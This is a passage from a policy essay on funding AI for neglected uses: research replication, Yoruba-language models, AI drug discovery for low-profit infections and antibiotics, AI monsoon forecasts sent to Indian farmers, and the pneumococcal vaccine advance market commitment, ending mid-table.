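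In a later call for proposals, IFP said it would consider only projects that address a market failure or a gap in policy. Applicants must explain why the market won't solve their problem fast enough, and they receive $10,000 if IFP publishes their plan. The call asks for ideas including automation for small laboratories, ways of getting drugs into particular tissues, and AI agents that use subsidised computing to check important papers. IFP also reported that a bill based on *The Replication Engine* was being drafted, that Brodeur and Barbarioli were building the system, and that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. With that much money available, some neglected projects may now need a good plan and someone to run them more than they need funding.

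### Whether everyone has a claim to benefit

The case for checking research doesn't depend on any view about inequality, since rich countries would gain from it too. The case for Yoruba does, because it means counting a poor person's gain at more than that person can pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, offer reasons for doing so. The two philosophers work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI may become, and they give five arguments:

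- People have rights to basics such as food, health and education. If a technology is the best feasible way to provide these, they have a claim to it, though this claim ends once their needs are met.
- Someone who can do enormous good at little cost ought to do it. Frontier AI is expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged against the size of the gain.
- It is unfair that life depends so heavily on where a person is born. A child in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one in a high-income country.
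- New technology draws on the knowledge and work of people around the world, who deserve something in return. Nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the practical course is to share the benefits with everyone.
- The rules of the world economy are coercive and often unjust, and those who profit from them share a duty to put this right.

The arguments reach the same conclusion from different premises, so someone who rejects one can still accept another. That conclusion is only that inventors have no moral right to keep all the benefit. Inventors could still earn more than others, and the arguments don't determine how much anyone is owed.

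They also don't show that AI in Yoruba is a better use of money than vaccines or cash. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept redistribution of AI profits as one way to meet the claim, but they think technology can sometimes get around the conditions and delays that hamper aid. Their evidence includes the benefits that mobile phones brought to poor countries. Phones spread there largely because companies found ways to sell them cheaply, so the example supports relying on markets as much as giving technology away.

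### Whether cheap general models will be enough

Much of the evidence supports the objection that these uses need no special effort. Models improved greatly in Yoruba without Yoruba speakers becoming a rich market, and companies built coding agents for programmers, not for people who check sociology papers. IFP itself notes that the design behind today's language models came from Google's efforts to improve search and sell more ads, and that the chips they run on descend from video game hardware. Paying for a special Yoruba model would be risky, because the next general model might beat it within a year.

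Spillovers from better models help less when the necessary data are missing or inaccessible. A better model can't learn how people speak in a district where nobody has recorded them, and it can't rerun a study without access to the data. Gao and Xiao started with 337 papers from a database of finance research and had to leave out 64 because the data were restricted, proprietary or collected by hand.

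General models also have to be tested for each particular use. Before a clinic relies on a model's medical advice in Hausa, people who know both medicine and Hausa have to judge its answers, and judge them again when the model changes. A set of questions with agreed answers makes each new round of testing cheaper, so it stays useful longer than a specialised model does.

Once a tool exists, someone has to get it to its users and act on what it finds. More than two billion people have no internet access. In research, when checking is cheap, the work shifts from finding possible errors to judging them. Scientists publish about three million papers a year. A checker run on all of them would raise about 14 million flags at the rate Bianchi and colleagues found, and more than two million of those would be false. Editors already avoid disputes over errors, even though they now face far fewer.

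Money won't remove every obstacle to checking published research. Gao and Xiao found the authors' data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers in their sample. Among papers claiming an effect in a particular direction, they reproduced 83% of the main estimates when they had such material and 39% when they didn't. The group with data or code was small, and authors who share their files may also be more careful. Still, journals could remove much of this obstacle by requiring data and code for publication wherever the law allows sharing. Brodeur says that many economics journals either have no such rule or don't enforce it.

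## AI drug discovery for infections that pay little

Researchers now use AI to choose a drug's target, usually a protein in the patient or the microbe, and to design molecules that act on it. Most of these systems are specialised models trained on chemical and biological data, not chatbots. If they make discovery much cheaper, developers could break even on smaller markets and might take on some diseases they now ignore. But companies could also spend the savings on more cancer drugs.

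### Which diseases the drugs treat

By December 2025, 117 drugs developed with AI's help had entered human trials, according to *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues. A summary in IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) says that 60 of them had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and eight had completed Phase 2, which looks for early signs that a drug works. None had full US approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

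Cancer gets the most attention by far. Dermawan and Alotaiq (2025), in *From Lab to Clinic*, sorted 173 studies of AI in drug development by disease:

| Disease area | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 126 | 73% |
| Skin | 10 | 6% |
| Digestive system | 9 | 5% |
| Nervous system | 9 | 5% |
| Immune system | 7 | 4% |
| Infections | 5 | 3% |
| Lungs, hormones and joints | 7 | 4% |

Tuberculosis, malaria and all the tropical infections together therefore make up at most 3%. The review's two example infections, COVID-19 and hepatitis B, both have patients in rich countries.

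Counting drugs instead of studies gives a smaller share for cancer. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that Jayatunga and colleagues found 75 AI-discovered compounds that had reached trials, with about half of the studies in cancer. Across the whole industry, BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports 9,036 cancer programmes in 2026, roughly 40% of all drugs in development. AI developers therefore seem to share the industry's preference for cancer and to hold it somewhat more strongly.

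Profit may not be the only reason cancer leads. *Computer-aided drug discovery* (2026) attributes the lead mostly to data, because researchers have already mapped the structures of many cancer targets and tested huge numbers of molecules on them. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023), which the British health charity wrote with Boston Consulting Group, found no equivalent datasets for infectious diseases, but it also warned that low commercial potential limits how much data anyone collects.

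COVID-19 helps to separate the effect of missing data from that of weak demand. Nobody had data on the virus before 2020, yet Wellcome found that about 70% of private AI investment in drug discovery over five years went to cancer, neurology and COVID-19. Once governments were willing to pay, researchers produced the data quickly. The American company Generate:Biomedicines took an AI-designed COVID-19 antibody from design to clinical trials in 17 months, then paused its development as a preventive drug when the market changed. A lack of data can delay work on a disease, but strong enough demand can get the data produced.

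### Rentosertib, a drug with paying patients

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs for no known reason and often kills within five years of diagnosis. Insurers already pay for treatment, and one drug, nintedanib, sells for more than €3 billion a year. Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, used AI to find a new drug target for the disease and a molecule, rentosertib, that blocks the target.

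In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes the drug's safety as manageable, but only 67% of the high-dose group completed treatment, against 88% on placebo, and seven patients across the trial stopped because of liver problems. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports that the trial will include 320 patients and run for 52 weeks.

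Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, says the company needs 9 to 18 months to produce a drug candidate, and after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico says its drug rentosertib went from target to human trials in under 30 months, but it then took nearly five years to get from its first human trial to Phase 3. Roland (2026) writes in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that development times across the industry lengthened in 2025 because trials took longer, partly due to slow enrolment, and companies waited longer between them.

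### What halving the cost of discovery would change

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated what each stage of development costs per approved drug. Their figures include the cost of failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. The table applies two changes to them, in millions of dollars:

| Stage | Original estimate | AI halves the cost of discovery | AI doubles success in Phase 2 |
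|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 674 | 337 | 337 |
| Preclinical tests, mostly in animals | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 592 | 592 | 296 |
| Phase 3 and approval | 362 | 362 | 362 |
| Total | 1,778 | 1,441 | 1,070 |
| Fall in revenue needed | | 19% | 40% |

The revenue a developer needs, after the cost of making and selling the drug, falls by the same percentage as the development cost F. Halving the cost of discovery lowers both by only 19%, and free discovery would lower them by 38%. In a later study, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues attributed 43% of development costs to work done before human trials, so halving the cost of all that work would save about 21%.

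Doubling the success rate in Phase 2 saves more because a company then needs half as many drugs in that phase, and in every earlier stage, for each approval. Wellcome's modelling also found that better odds in human trials would matter more than cheaper discovery. So far there is little evidence that AI improves success in Phase 2. Roland reports that, in a small sample, AI-assisted drugs at small companies recently passed Phase 1 75% of the time, well above the rate for similar companies, but did no better than others in Phase 2. This pattern would make sense if AI has become good at designing safe molecules that behave predictably in the body, but not at predicting which targets matter in a disease.

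A 19% saving helps drug development for a disease whose market is slightly too small, but does almost nothing for sleeping sickness. The saving is even smaller for a donor who doesn't need a financial return and so counts only cash spending. Discovery accounts for $219 million of the $873 million in cash spending in Paul's figures, so halving it would save 13%. That would still pay for more projects at the non-profit partnerships that develop drugs for neglected diseases, though their trials often cost far less than those in Paul's figures.

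### Antibiotics held in reserve

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors keep new ones for patients whom older drugs can't cure. This protects everyone, but few people use a new antibiotic while its patent lasts, so sales are low even in rich countries. New antibiotics often bring in $11 million a year or less, while a developer needs more than $300 million, according to IntuitionLabs' *Generative AI Antibiotic Discovery*. A 19% fall in development costs would reduce the amount needed to about $243 million.

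Scientific difficulty is part of the problem, since many dangerous bacteria have an outer membrane that keeps drugs out. But success in the laboratory hasn't been enough to keep companies in business. Better discovery tools wouldn't have saved the American company Achaogen, which won approval for an antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April, after sales of around $1 million.

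The best-known AI-found antibiotic, halicin, came from a search that James Collins, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2020. They tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results to predict which other molecules would stop it growing. They then used the network to search a library of about 6,000 existing compounds and found halicin, which another group had studied as a possible diabetes drug. Halicin killed many resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cleared infections in mice. Government agencies and philanthropists paid for the work.

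Five years later, halicin had still not reached human trials. Collins helped found a non-profit, Phare Bio, to develop antibiotics from his laboratory's AI work. Phare Bio has received money from Google's charitable arm and a group of donors called the Audacious Project. The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, awarded it $27 million for a project that uses AI to screen molecules and design new ones.

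Phare Bio aims to develop 15 preclinical antibiotics by 2030. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) reports that 7.9% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. At that rate, about one of the 15 would be approved if all of them entered trials. The large trials would cost far more than ARPA-H's award. Phare Bio has partnered with Basilea, a Swiss company that sells anti-infective drugs, but a company that funds the trials still needs a reason to expect its money back.

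Investors funded a different candidate, REC-3964, which the American company Recursion developed against *C. difficile*, a gut infection common in hospitals. The drug blocks the bacterium's toxin instead of killing the bacterium. Recursion dropped it in May 2025, after it had reached human trials. The company dropped two drugs for rare diseases at the same time, so poor prospects for infection drugs may not have been the main reason. Still, the decision fits Acemoglu and Linn's suggestion that profit matters more when companies choose which drugs to finish than when they begin research.

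### Paying for antibiotics by subscription

A health service can pay a company to keep an antibiotic available instead of paying for each dose. Suppose a hospital system treats 500 patients a year with a new antibiotic, at £5,000 each. The company earns £2.5 million and has a reason to encourage wider use. With a subscription of £10 million a year, it earns the same whether doctors treat 50 patients or 5,000. Under an advance purchase commitment for a vaccine, by contrast, the payment depends on how much of the product people take.

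NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* describes how the British scheme works. A panel of experts scores each drug on its value to the health service, and the score determines the fee in England:

| Score, as a share of the maximum | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million |

The company must guarantee supply and can't base its sales staff's pay on how much they sell. Contracts initially last three years, and the health service can extend them to 15 years in total. This is pull funding, because a drug must be approved, or close to approval, before its maker can apply.

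An NHS subscription pilot began in 2022 with two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* reports that the annual fee was £10 million and could double in the expanded scheme. The pilot showed that a health service can agree on a fee that doesn't depend on how many doses it uses, but not whether subscriptions lead to new antibiotics, because both drugs were already on the market.

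Expansion has been slow. The health service invited bids in August 2024, with a budget of £100 million a year according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. The NHS England tender notice gave a start date of 1 April 2026. In June 2026 a health minister told Parliament that awards were likely in November and contracts would start in the first quarter of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026). A small company waiting for its first revenue might not survive such a delay.

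England is also too small a market to support a new antibiotic alone. Its economy is about 6% of the combined economies of the G7, seven large rich democracies. If all seven countries paid at England's rate, the highest fee would bring in roughly $400 million a year and the lowest about $100 million. The best new antibiotics would then exceed the $300 million threshold, which no plausible saving on discovery could achieve. The scheme would do less for diseases of poor countries. The priority bacteria listed in NHS England's guidance don't include the one that causes tuberculosis.

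### New uses for old drugs

Finding a new use for a drug whose patent has expired earns almost nothing. A company may be able to patent the new use, but it can't easily stop doctors from prescribing cheap copies made by other companies, so the share s that a developer collects is close to zero. The drug already exists and doctors know much about its safety, so discovery is not the main expense, but someone still has to pay for trials to find out whether it works for the new disease.

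The best-known AI success in this area involved a patented drug. In early 2020 the British company BenevolentAI searched the scientific literature for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine* recounts that clinical trials later confirmed the benefit. Eli Lilly sold baricitinib, so it had a commercial reason to help pay for trials.

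Britain's publicly funded RECOVERY trial, one of the trials that confirmed it, had earlier found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors could think of trying a steroid without AI, but they needed someone to fund a large trial of a drug that would earn little profit.

Every Cure, an American non-profit, uses AI to rank about 4,000 approved drugs as possible treatments for some 18,000 diseases, with up to $48.3 million from ARPA-H. In 2025 researchers linked to it described a patient with Castleman disease, a rare disorder of the lymph nodes, who had run out of other treatments. Their AI model ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug that now has cheaper copies, as the best option, and the patient went into remission after taking it. One recovery isn't enough to tell how often the drug would work. Searches like this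 have mostly produced ranked lists and a few striking cases, and testing more of their suggestions would need public money like that which paid for the RECOVERY trial.

### Shared tools and missing data

Work on profitable diseases could still help neglected ones by producing better AI models. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and researchers use these free predictions to look for drug targets in malaria and leishmaniasis, a disease spread by sandflies. General-purpose AI models have also begun to design proteins. The review *AI-powered drug discovery for neglected diseases* (2025) reports that AI screening has produced several new drug candidates for malaria, some already in preclinical or clinical development. Wellcome notes that some companies have also opened their tools to researchers working on neglected infections.

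Some of the missing data may be inexpensive to collect. The halicin search started from tests of only 2,335 molecules, which a university laboratory can afford. A similar public dataset for each major neglected microbe would be widely useful but unprofitable, so it is a good candidate for push funding. These datasets would be harder to make for microbes that grow slowly or barely survive in a dish, and information on how drugs behave in patients costs far more.

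Researchers in the affected countries have little money to adopt these tools. Africa has more than 85% of the world's cases of neglected tropical diseases and produces 2–3% of the world's scientific output, according to figures quoted in *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026). The programme described there offers African teams six months of mentoring and $10,000 to use AI in existing drug projects. By comparison, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that works mainly on cancer and immune diseases, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

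For tuberculosis, AI has made more progress in diagnosis than in drug discovery. Researchers have used deep learning to find compounds that kill the bacterium in the laboratory, according to *Global Research Trends and Insights on AI Usage in Tuberculosis* (2026). Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over. Developers can test this software on X-rays that clinics already have, whereas a new drug needs years of trials. The software also finds patients whom existing drugs can cure.

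## AI monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025 the Indian government sent 38 million farmers a forecast of when the monsoon rains would reach them. Most of them could have paid very little for it, and a company would have struggled to charge them at all. They got it because Google and a European public agency had already built AI weather models and released them for free, and governments and charities paid for the remaining work. These models predict only the weather, so they aren't frontier AI, but the case shows that a free model may still need government and charity funding before poor people can use it.

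### Why the date matters and why companies don't sell it

Much of Indian farming depends on about four months of monsoon rain. A farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the seed if a dry spell follows, and one who waits too long gets a shorter growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) estimates from district records that a monsoon three weeks late lowers rice yields by 2–3% and cotton yields by 5–9%, even when total rainfall is the same. A farmer who knows a month ahead when the monsoon will arrive can change crops, plant more land or look for work in town.

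The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the government's weather service, forecasts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, the southern state where it usually arrives first. But that date has almost no relation to when the rains start elsewhere. For the rest of the country, the IMD forecast the monsoon's advance only one to three days ahead, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026).

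A forecast is close to a pure public good. Another farmer can use it at almost no extra cost, and anyone who buys it can tell the neighbours, so the share s that a seller collects is tiny. Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) notes that some firms sell forecasts to agribusinesses or governments instead. Farmers were willing to pay little for a forecast that Burlig and colleagues offered them. The researchers suspected that some farmers bid low because they could hear the forecast from others, but found no sign that it spread to other farmers in the same villages that season. Lack of money or doubts about an unfamiliar product may therefore also explain the low bids.

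Forecasting was also expensive. A conventional weather model solves the equations of physics for the whole atmosphere, step by step, on a supercomputer, and the infrastructure can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) notes that one-day forecasts in some poor countries have been less accurate than seven-day forecasts in rich ones. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how conditions change over a few hours. Training it takes a lot of computing, but some trained models can make a forecast on a desktop computer. Forecasting without a supercomputer matters most for countries poorer than India, because India's weather service already has supercomputers.

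### Testing the models on Indian rain

By 2025 several organisations had released global AI weather models, but nobody knew whether the models could predict when the monsoon would start in a particular part of India. Masiwal and colleagues tested six of them alongside the conventional model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an agency that 35 countries support.

To make the forecasts useful to farmers, the team defined the monsoon's start as the first five-day wet spell with as much rain as is typical for the area's rainy season. They ignored spells before the date the monsoon normally reaches Kerala. They then ran the models from the weather recorded on past dates and compared the predictions with measurements from Indian rain gauges. Most of the AI models were trained on weather data since 1979, so testing them on those years could have made them look more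 accurate than they were. India's rainfall records go back to 1901, so the team could also test the models on 1965 to 1978.

Nearly all the models were more accurate than the historical average date up to about 15 days ahead. In central India, their error was typically about two days smaller. Beyond 15 days, most did no better than the average, although some were still slightly more accurate up to around three weeks ahead.

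The team picked Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). NeuralGCM uses physics for large movements of air and a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation, while AIFS learned entirely from data. In the published results, no model did best on every measure, and ECMWF's conventional model did about as well as the best AI models. Yet the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the testing, announced that the two chosen models had consistently outperformed the other AI and conventional models. The team rejected some of the others for practical reasons. GenCast, another Google model, performed well but took about 100 times as much computing, and the developers of the Chinese model FuXi-S2S had not released what others would need to run it.

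### Combining AI with what farmers already know

A forecast is useful only if it improves on what a farmer would have guessed without it. Aitken and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of a farmer who knows when the rains usually start and can see whether they have started this year.

In one area, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after June 26. That figure is a share of all years, and the rains have yet to start by June 26 in only about 21.4% of them. For a farmer still waiting on that date, the chance is therefore 9 ÷ 21.4, or 42%.

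The AI models alone did not reliably beat this imaginary farmer at forecasting more than a week ahead. Their forecasts were overconfident and didn't extend far enough to show whether a wet spell would last. The team used a regression to combine the farmer's odds with the rainfall predicted by both AI models. It gave more weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when the rains usually continue. For each of the next four weeks, it produced a probability that the rains would start that week.

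The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. For 2000 to 2024, the blend was about 15% better than the informed farmer one week ahead and slightly better four weeks ahead. For 1965 to 1978, when records of the atmosphere were poorer, the gains were smaller and extended only to forecasts three weeks ahead.

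### The 2025 season

The monsoon reached mainland India on May 24, eight days early, and many people expected it to be early everywhere. By May 29 it had stopped moving north, and it didn't advance again for more than two weeks. Starting from the weather on May 20, both AI models had predicted heavy rain in the south followed by almost three dry weeks across much of central India. The Innovation Commission says farmers received no other forecast of the pause.

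The blend was about as accurate in 2025 as in a normal year. Its Brier score was about 20% better than that of the historical average, compared with 5–10% in earlier years, mainly because the historical average was less accurate than usual. The blend also beat the informed farmer. This was a good test because the team had archived the forecasts before the rains came, but it covered only one season.

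Farmers in 13 states got weekly monsoon forecasts by text message in five languages. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that provides digital advice to farmers, tested the wording with them first. They understood percentages better when the message also gave the odds out of 100. Each forecast covered an area about 200 kilometres across, and conditions can vary a lot within it. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had started before the first message went out, so fewer than 38 million farmers got a useful warning.

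The costs were spread widely:

| Part | Supplier | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Google | Google |
| AIFS | ECMWF | Member governments |
| Rainfall records | IMD | Indian government |
| Testing and blending | University of Chicago, University of California, Berkeley, and Indian researchers | Gates Foundation, AIM for Scale and University of Chicago |
| Message design | Precision Development | The same three funders |
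| Text messages | Ministry of Agriculture | Indian government |

AIM for Scale is an initiative that helps governments spread proven farming innovations, and its first funders were the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates. According to the Innovation Commission, producing the forecasts, testing the messages and sending them cost about $1 million in total, or $0.027 per farmer. Less than $200,000 of that went to sending the messages. The total excludes what Google and ECMWF spent developing their models.

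### What a randomised trial found

The best evidence on how farmers use a monsoon forecast comes from a trial by Burlig and colleagues in 2022, three years before the national programme. The trial used a different forecast, produced by a statistical method from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that predicts the monsoon's arrival in the state of Telangana about 40 days ahead. The method had been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years.

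The researchers randomly assigned 250 villages with little irrigation to three groups. They offered the forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and nothing in the other 100. About 1,240 households took part. Before the season, each farmer spread ten beans across a calendar to show when the rains were likely to come. The forecast correctly predicted an average arrival date, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain.

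Farmers offered the forecast had expectations 26% closer to the true date. The table shows how their decisions and profits differed from those of similar farmers without the forecast. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance (p above 0.1).

| | Had expected early rain | Had expected average timing | Had expected late rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% | −3%* | +21% |
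| Spending on the farm | −9%* | −4%* | +31% |
| Share growing a cash crop | +2 points* | +5 points* | +17 points |
| Farm profit | −$401 | −$119* | −$65* |

Farmers clearly acted on the forecast, but it is unclear whether it made farming more profitable. Floods in July damaged many crops, and the farmers who had invested more had more to lose. Among households without flood losses, those who had expected late rain earned about $500 more with the forecast, but the margin of error was larger than that. The farmers who cut back earned $401 less from farming, which is also puzzling. They may have earned about $80 more from other businesses, but that estimate is uncertain too and wouldn't make up the difference.

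Among all farmers offered the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7%, and a combined index of consumption, assets and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are barely statistically significant (p = 0.040 and 0.048), and the food result is no longer significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The forecast probably helped, but data from one season in two districts can't show by how much.

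Accounts of the national programme sometimes claim more. *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (Graham and Hoyer, 2025), an article on Google's blog, says the Chicago research found that forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual income. The October 2025 version of the trial paper does not include that result.

The national programme had no comparable trial. In surveys by government call centres in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers reported changing their crops, sowing dates, land preparation or other inputs, according to Voice&Data's *AI adoption accelerates in agriculture with new govt measures*. The surveys had no comparison group, so they cannot show how many would have done so anyway. The programme's text messages may also have had less effect than the trial's forecast, which a staff member from a trusted research organisation explained in person.

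### A hundred dollars for every dollar

Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who also worked on purchase commitments for vaccines, says the forecasts are "likely generating more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested by the government". Kremer helped design the blended forecast, and the Innovation Commission's report discloses that he co-founded Precision Development and sits on its board.

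The estimate depends heavily on the low cost. At $0.027 per farmer, a forecast returns $100 per dollar if it is worth $2.70 to the average recipient. The Innovation Commission cites four randomised trials in which forecasts were worth between $5 and $141 per farmer. If the 2025 messages were worth even 60% of the lowest of these values, or $3 per farmer, Kremer's estimate would hold.

But none of the four trials tested the 2025 forecast. One, in Colombia, sent farmers crop prices along with weather information, and its estimated saving of $103 is imprecise. Another, in the Indian state of Odisha, included farming advice. In a fifth trial, in Maharashtra, farmers received up to 100 messages a month about weather, prices and crops but did not change their behaviour. Small trials also can't show how crop prices change when millions of farmers get the same forecast and plant more of the same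 crop.

Arun Shanker, a plant scientist at India's Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture, told SciDev.Net in *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025) that a mistaken forecast of early rain can kill seedlings and force farmers to pay for sowing again. He wants the messages to include soil moisture, heat stress, the dryness of the air and how sensitive the crop is at each stage. Giving probabilities reduces the danger, because a farmer who can't afford to lose the seed can wait for better odds, but it doesn't help farmers judge whether the soil in a particular field is wet enough. Adding the information Shanker wants would probably make the messages more useful, but it would require much more local data and raise the cost per farmer.

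The 100-to-1 figure is therefore possible but unproven. The case for the programme doesn't depend on it, since an average benefit of ten cents per farmer would still be nearly four times the cost. A trial that sent the messages to some randomly chosen districts a season before others would give a much better estimate.

### The 2026 season and India's own AI model

In May 2026 the IMD launched its own AI model for forecasting the monsoon (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). The season that followed was bad. The IMD had forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by May 26, five days earlier than usual, with a four-day margin of error. It arrived about five days after that margin ended (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). That forecast covers only Kerala, so it doesn't test how well AI predicts the rains elsewhere.

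*June Ends With Large Deficit Rainfall* (Sharma, 2026) reports that June rainfall was 40% below normal, the lowest for that month since 2014. Farmers had planted 35.1 million hectares, compared with 41.3 million a year earlier, according to The Pioneer's *Monsoon rains to pick up in July, boost kharif crop sowing* (2026). That is a fall of 15%, although the article says 21%. The delay especially hurt soybean and cotton, and the government advised farmers to switch to crops that grow faster and need less water. A reliable warning in May would have given farmers time to buy different seed.

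Local advice for farmers was still weak despite better models. In *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) list weak local advisories among the threats to small farmers that season, along with erratic rain and limited irrigation. They call for tools that help farmers make decisions about individual fields.

### Reaching 100 million farmers

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million in grants to bring AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million small farmers within three years. The work will cover South and Southeast Asia and East Africa (OpenAI Foundation, *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). Six organisations will receive the money, including most of those behind the Indian programme. The universities will help national weather services adapt AI models, and Precision Development will work on turning forecasts into advice.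 Digital Green, another non-profit, will add the forecasts to a farming chatbot with more than 2.1 million users. AIM for Scale will receive $10 million and pass part of it to CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre, to predict outbreaks of wheat disease (Toler, *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services*).

This is push funding, and almost all of it appears to be for adapting and delivering forecasts rather than building a new weather model. It comes to $0.60 per farmer, or $0.20 a year, about seven times what the Indian programme cost. The difference is partly because the grants also pay for chatbots and disease forecasts. But India also had advantages that many countries lack, including more than a century of rainfall records and a government list of over 100 million farmers' phone numbers. A short rainfall record may be less of a problem than it seems, because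 the blend lost little accuracy when Aitken and colleagues gave it fewer years of data. Countries without phone lists could use radio.

Farmers got the most expensive part, the weather model, as a spillover. Weather models are unusually likely to produce spillovers because the atmosphere is connected, so even a model built to forecast European weather has to simulate the air over India. Maize breeders, by contrast, can develop a variety for Iowa without knowing anything about Kenya's insects. The spillover also depended on developers' willingness to release their models and on decades of public weather data that Google could use for training.

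The free models needed about $1 million of further work to test them, blend them with local records and get the results to farmers. No company had a reason to pay for that, much as no company would breed cassava that farmers could replant for free. The lack of a good model was not always the main obstacle. Researchers published the method behind the Telangana forecast in 2016, but six years later Burlig and colleagues still needed research grants to bring it to 100 villages.

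Forecasts should be easier to sustain than drug development when donors leave. Much of the money in India went to work that needn't be repeated every year. At Indian prices, texting 100 million farmers costs less than $500,000 a season. Governments could afford that after the OpenAI Foundation's grants end, but they would also need staff who can test new models and notice when a forecast stops working.

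## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment and whether it would work for AI

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a form of pull funding, unlike the push funding behind the monsoon forecasts. A donor makes a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a stated standard, before the product exists or before anyone supplies it at scale. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion through an AMC for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries.

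### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company could build a vaccine factory for $300 million and then make 300 million doses over ten years at a cost of $1 each. Ignoring interest, it needs $2 a dose to break even. Poor countries get many of their vaccines through one large aid-funded buyer, and once the factory exists, that buyer can offer $1.20. The company would accept, because selling at $1.20 is better than leaving the factory idle, and it would lose $240 million. A company that foresees this doesn't build the factory, even if the buyer would have paid $2 for every dose.

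Economists call this the hold-up problem. It applies to research spending as well as factories. Patents don't solve it, because they keep out rival sellers but don't stop a powerful buyer from pushing the price down.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built a formal model of the problem. Let c be the cost of making a dose and κ the cost of the factory capacity behind it. Ideally, the company would build enough capacity for all the doses the buyer would want at a price of c + κ. Without a commitment, it builds only enough for the doses the buyer would want at this higher price:

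c + κ/β

Here β is the company's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. In the example, c and κ are both $1. If the company and the buyer split the gains evenly, β is ½, and the company builds as though each dose cost $3 instead of $2. As β approaches 0, it builds nothing.

A commitment fixes the payment before the company invests. The donors have to put the money out of their own reach, since a company would otherwise expect them to bargain as before. But even a binding commitment can fail. Suppose a fund pays a fixed subsidy per dose until the money runs out, and only one company supplies the vaccine. With half the capacity, the company takes twice as long to collect the same money, but if the unspent money earns interest for the fund, the company loses nothing by waiting. It therefore has no reason to build a larger factory. To avoid this problem, the expert group that advised on the pneumococcal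 AMC, which included Kremer and his co-authors, recommended tying each company's share of the fund to how much it promised to supply.

### The terms of the pneumococcal AMC

Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, launched the pneumococcal vaccine commitment in 2009. The World Bank held the donors' money, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, signed the contracts with manufacturers.

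| Term | Pneumococcal AMC |
|---|---|
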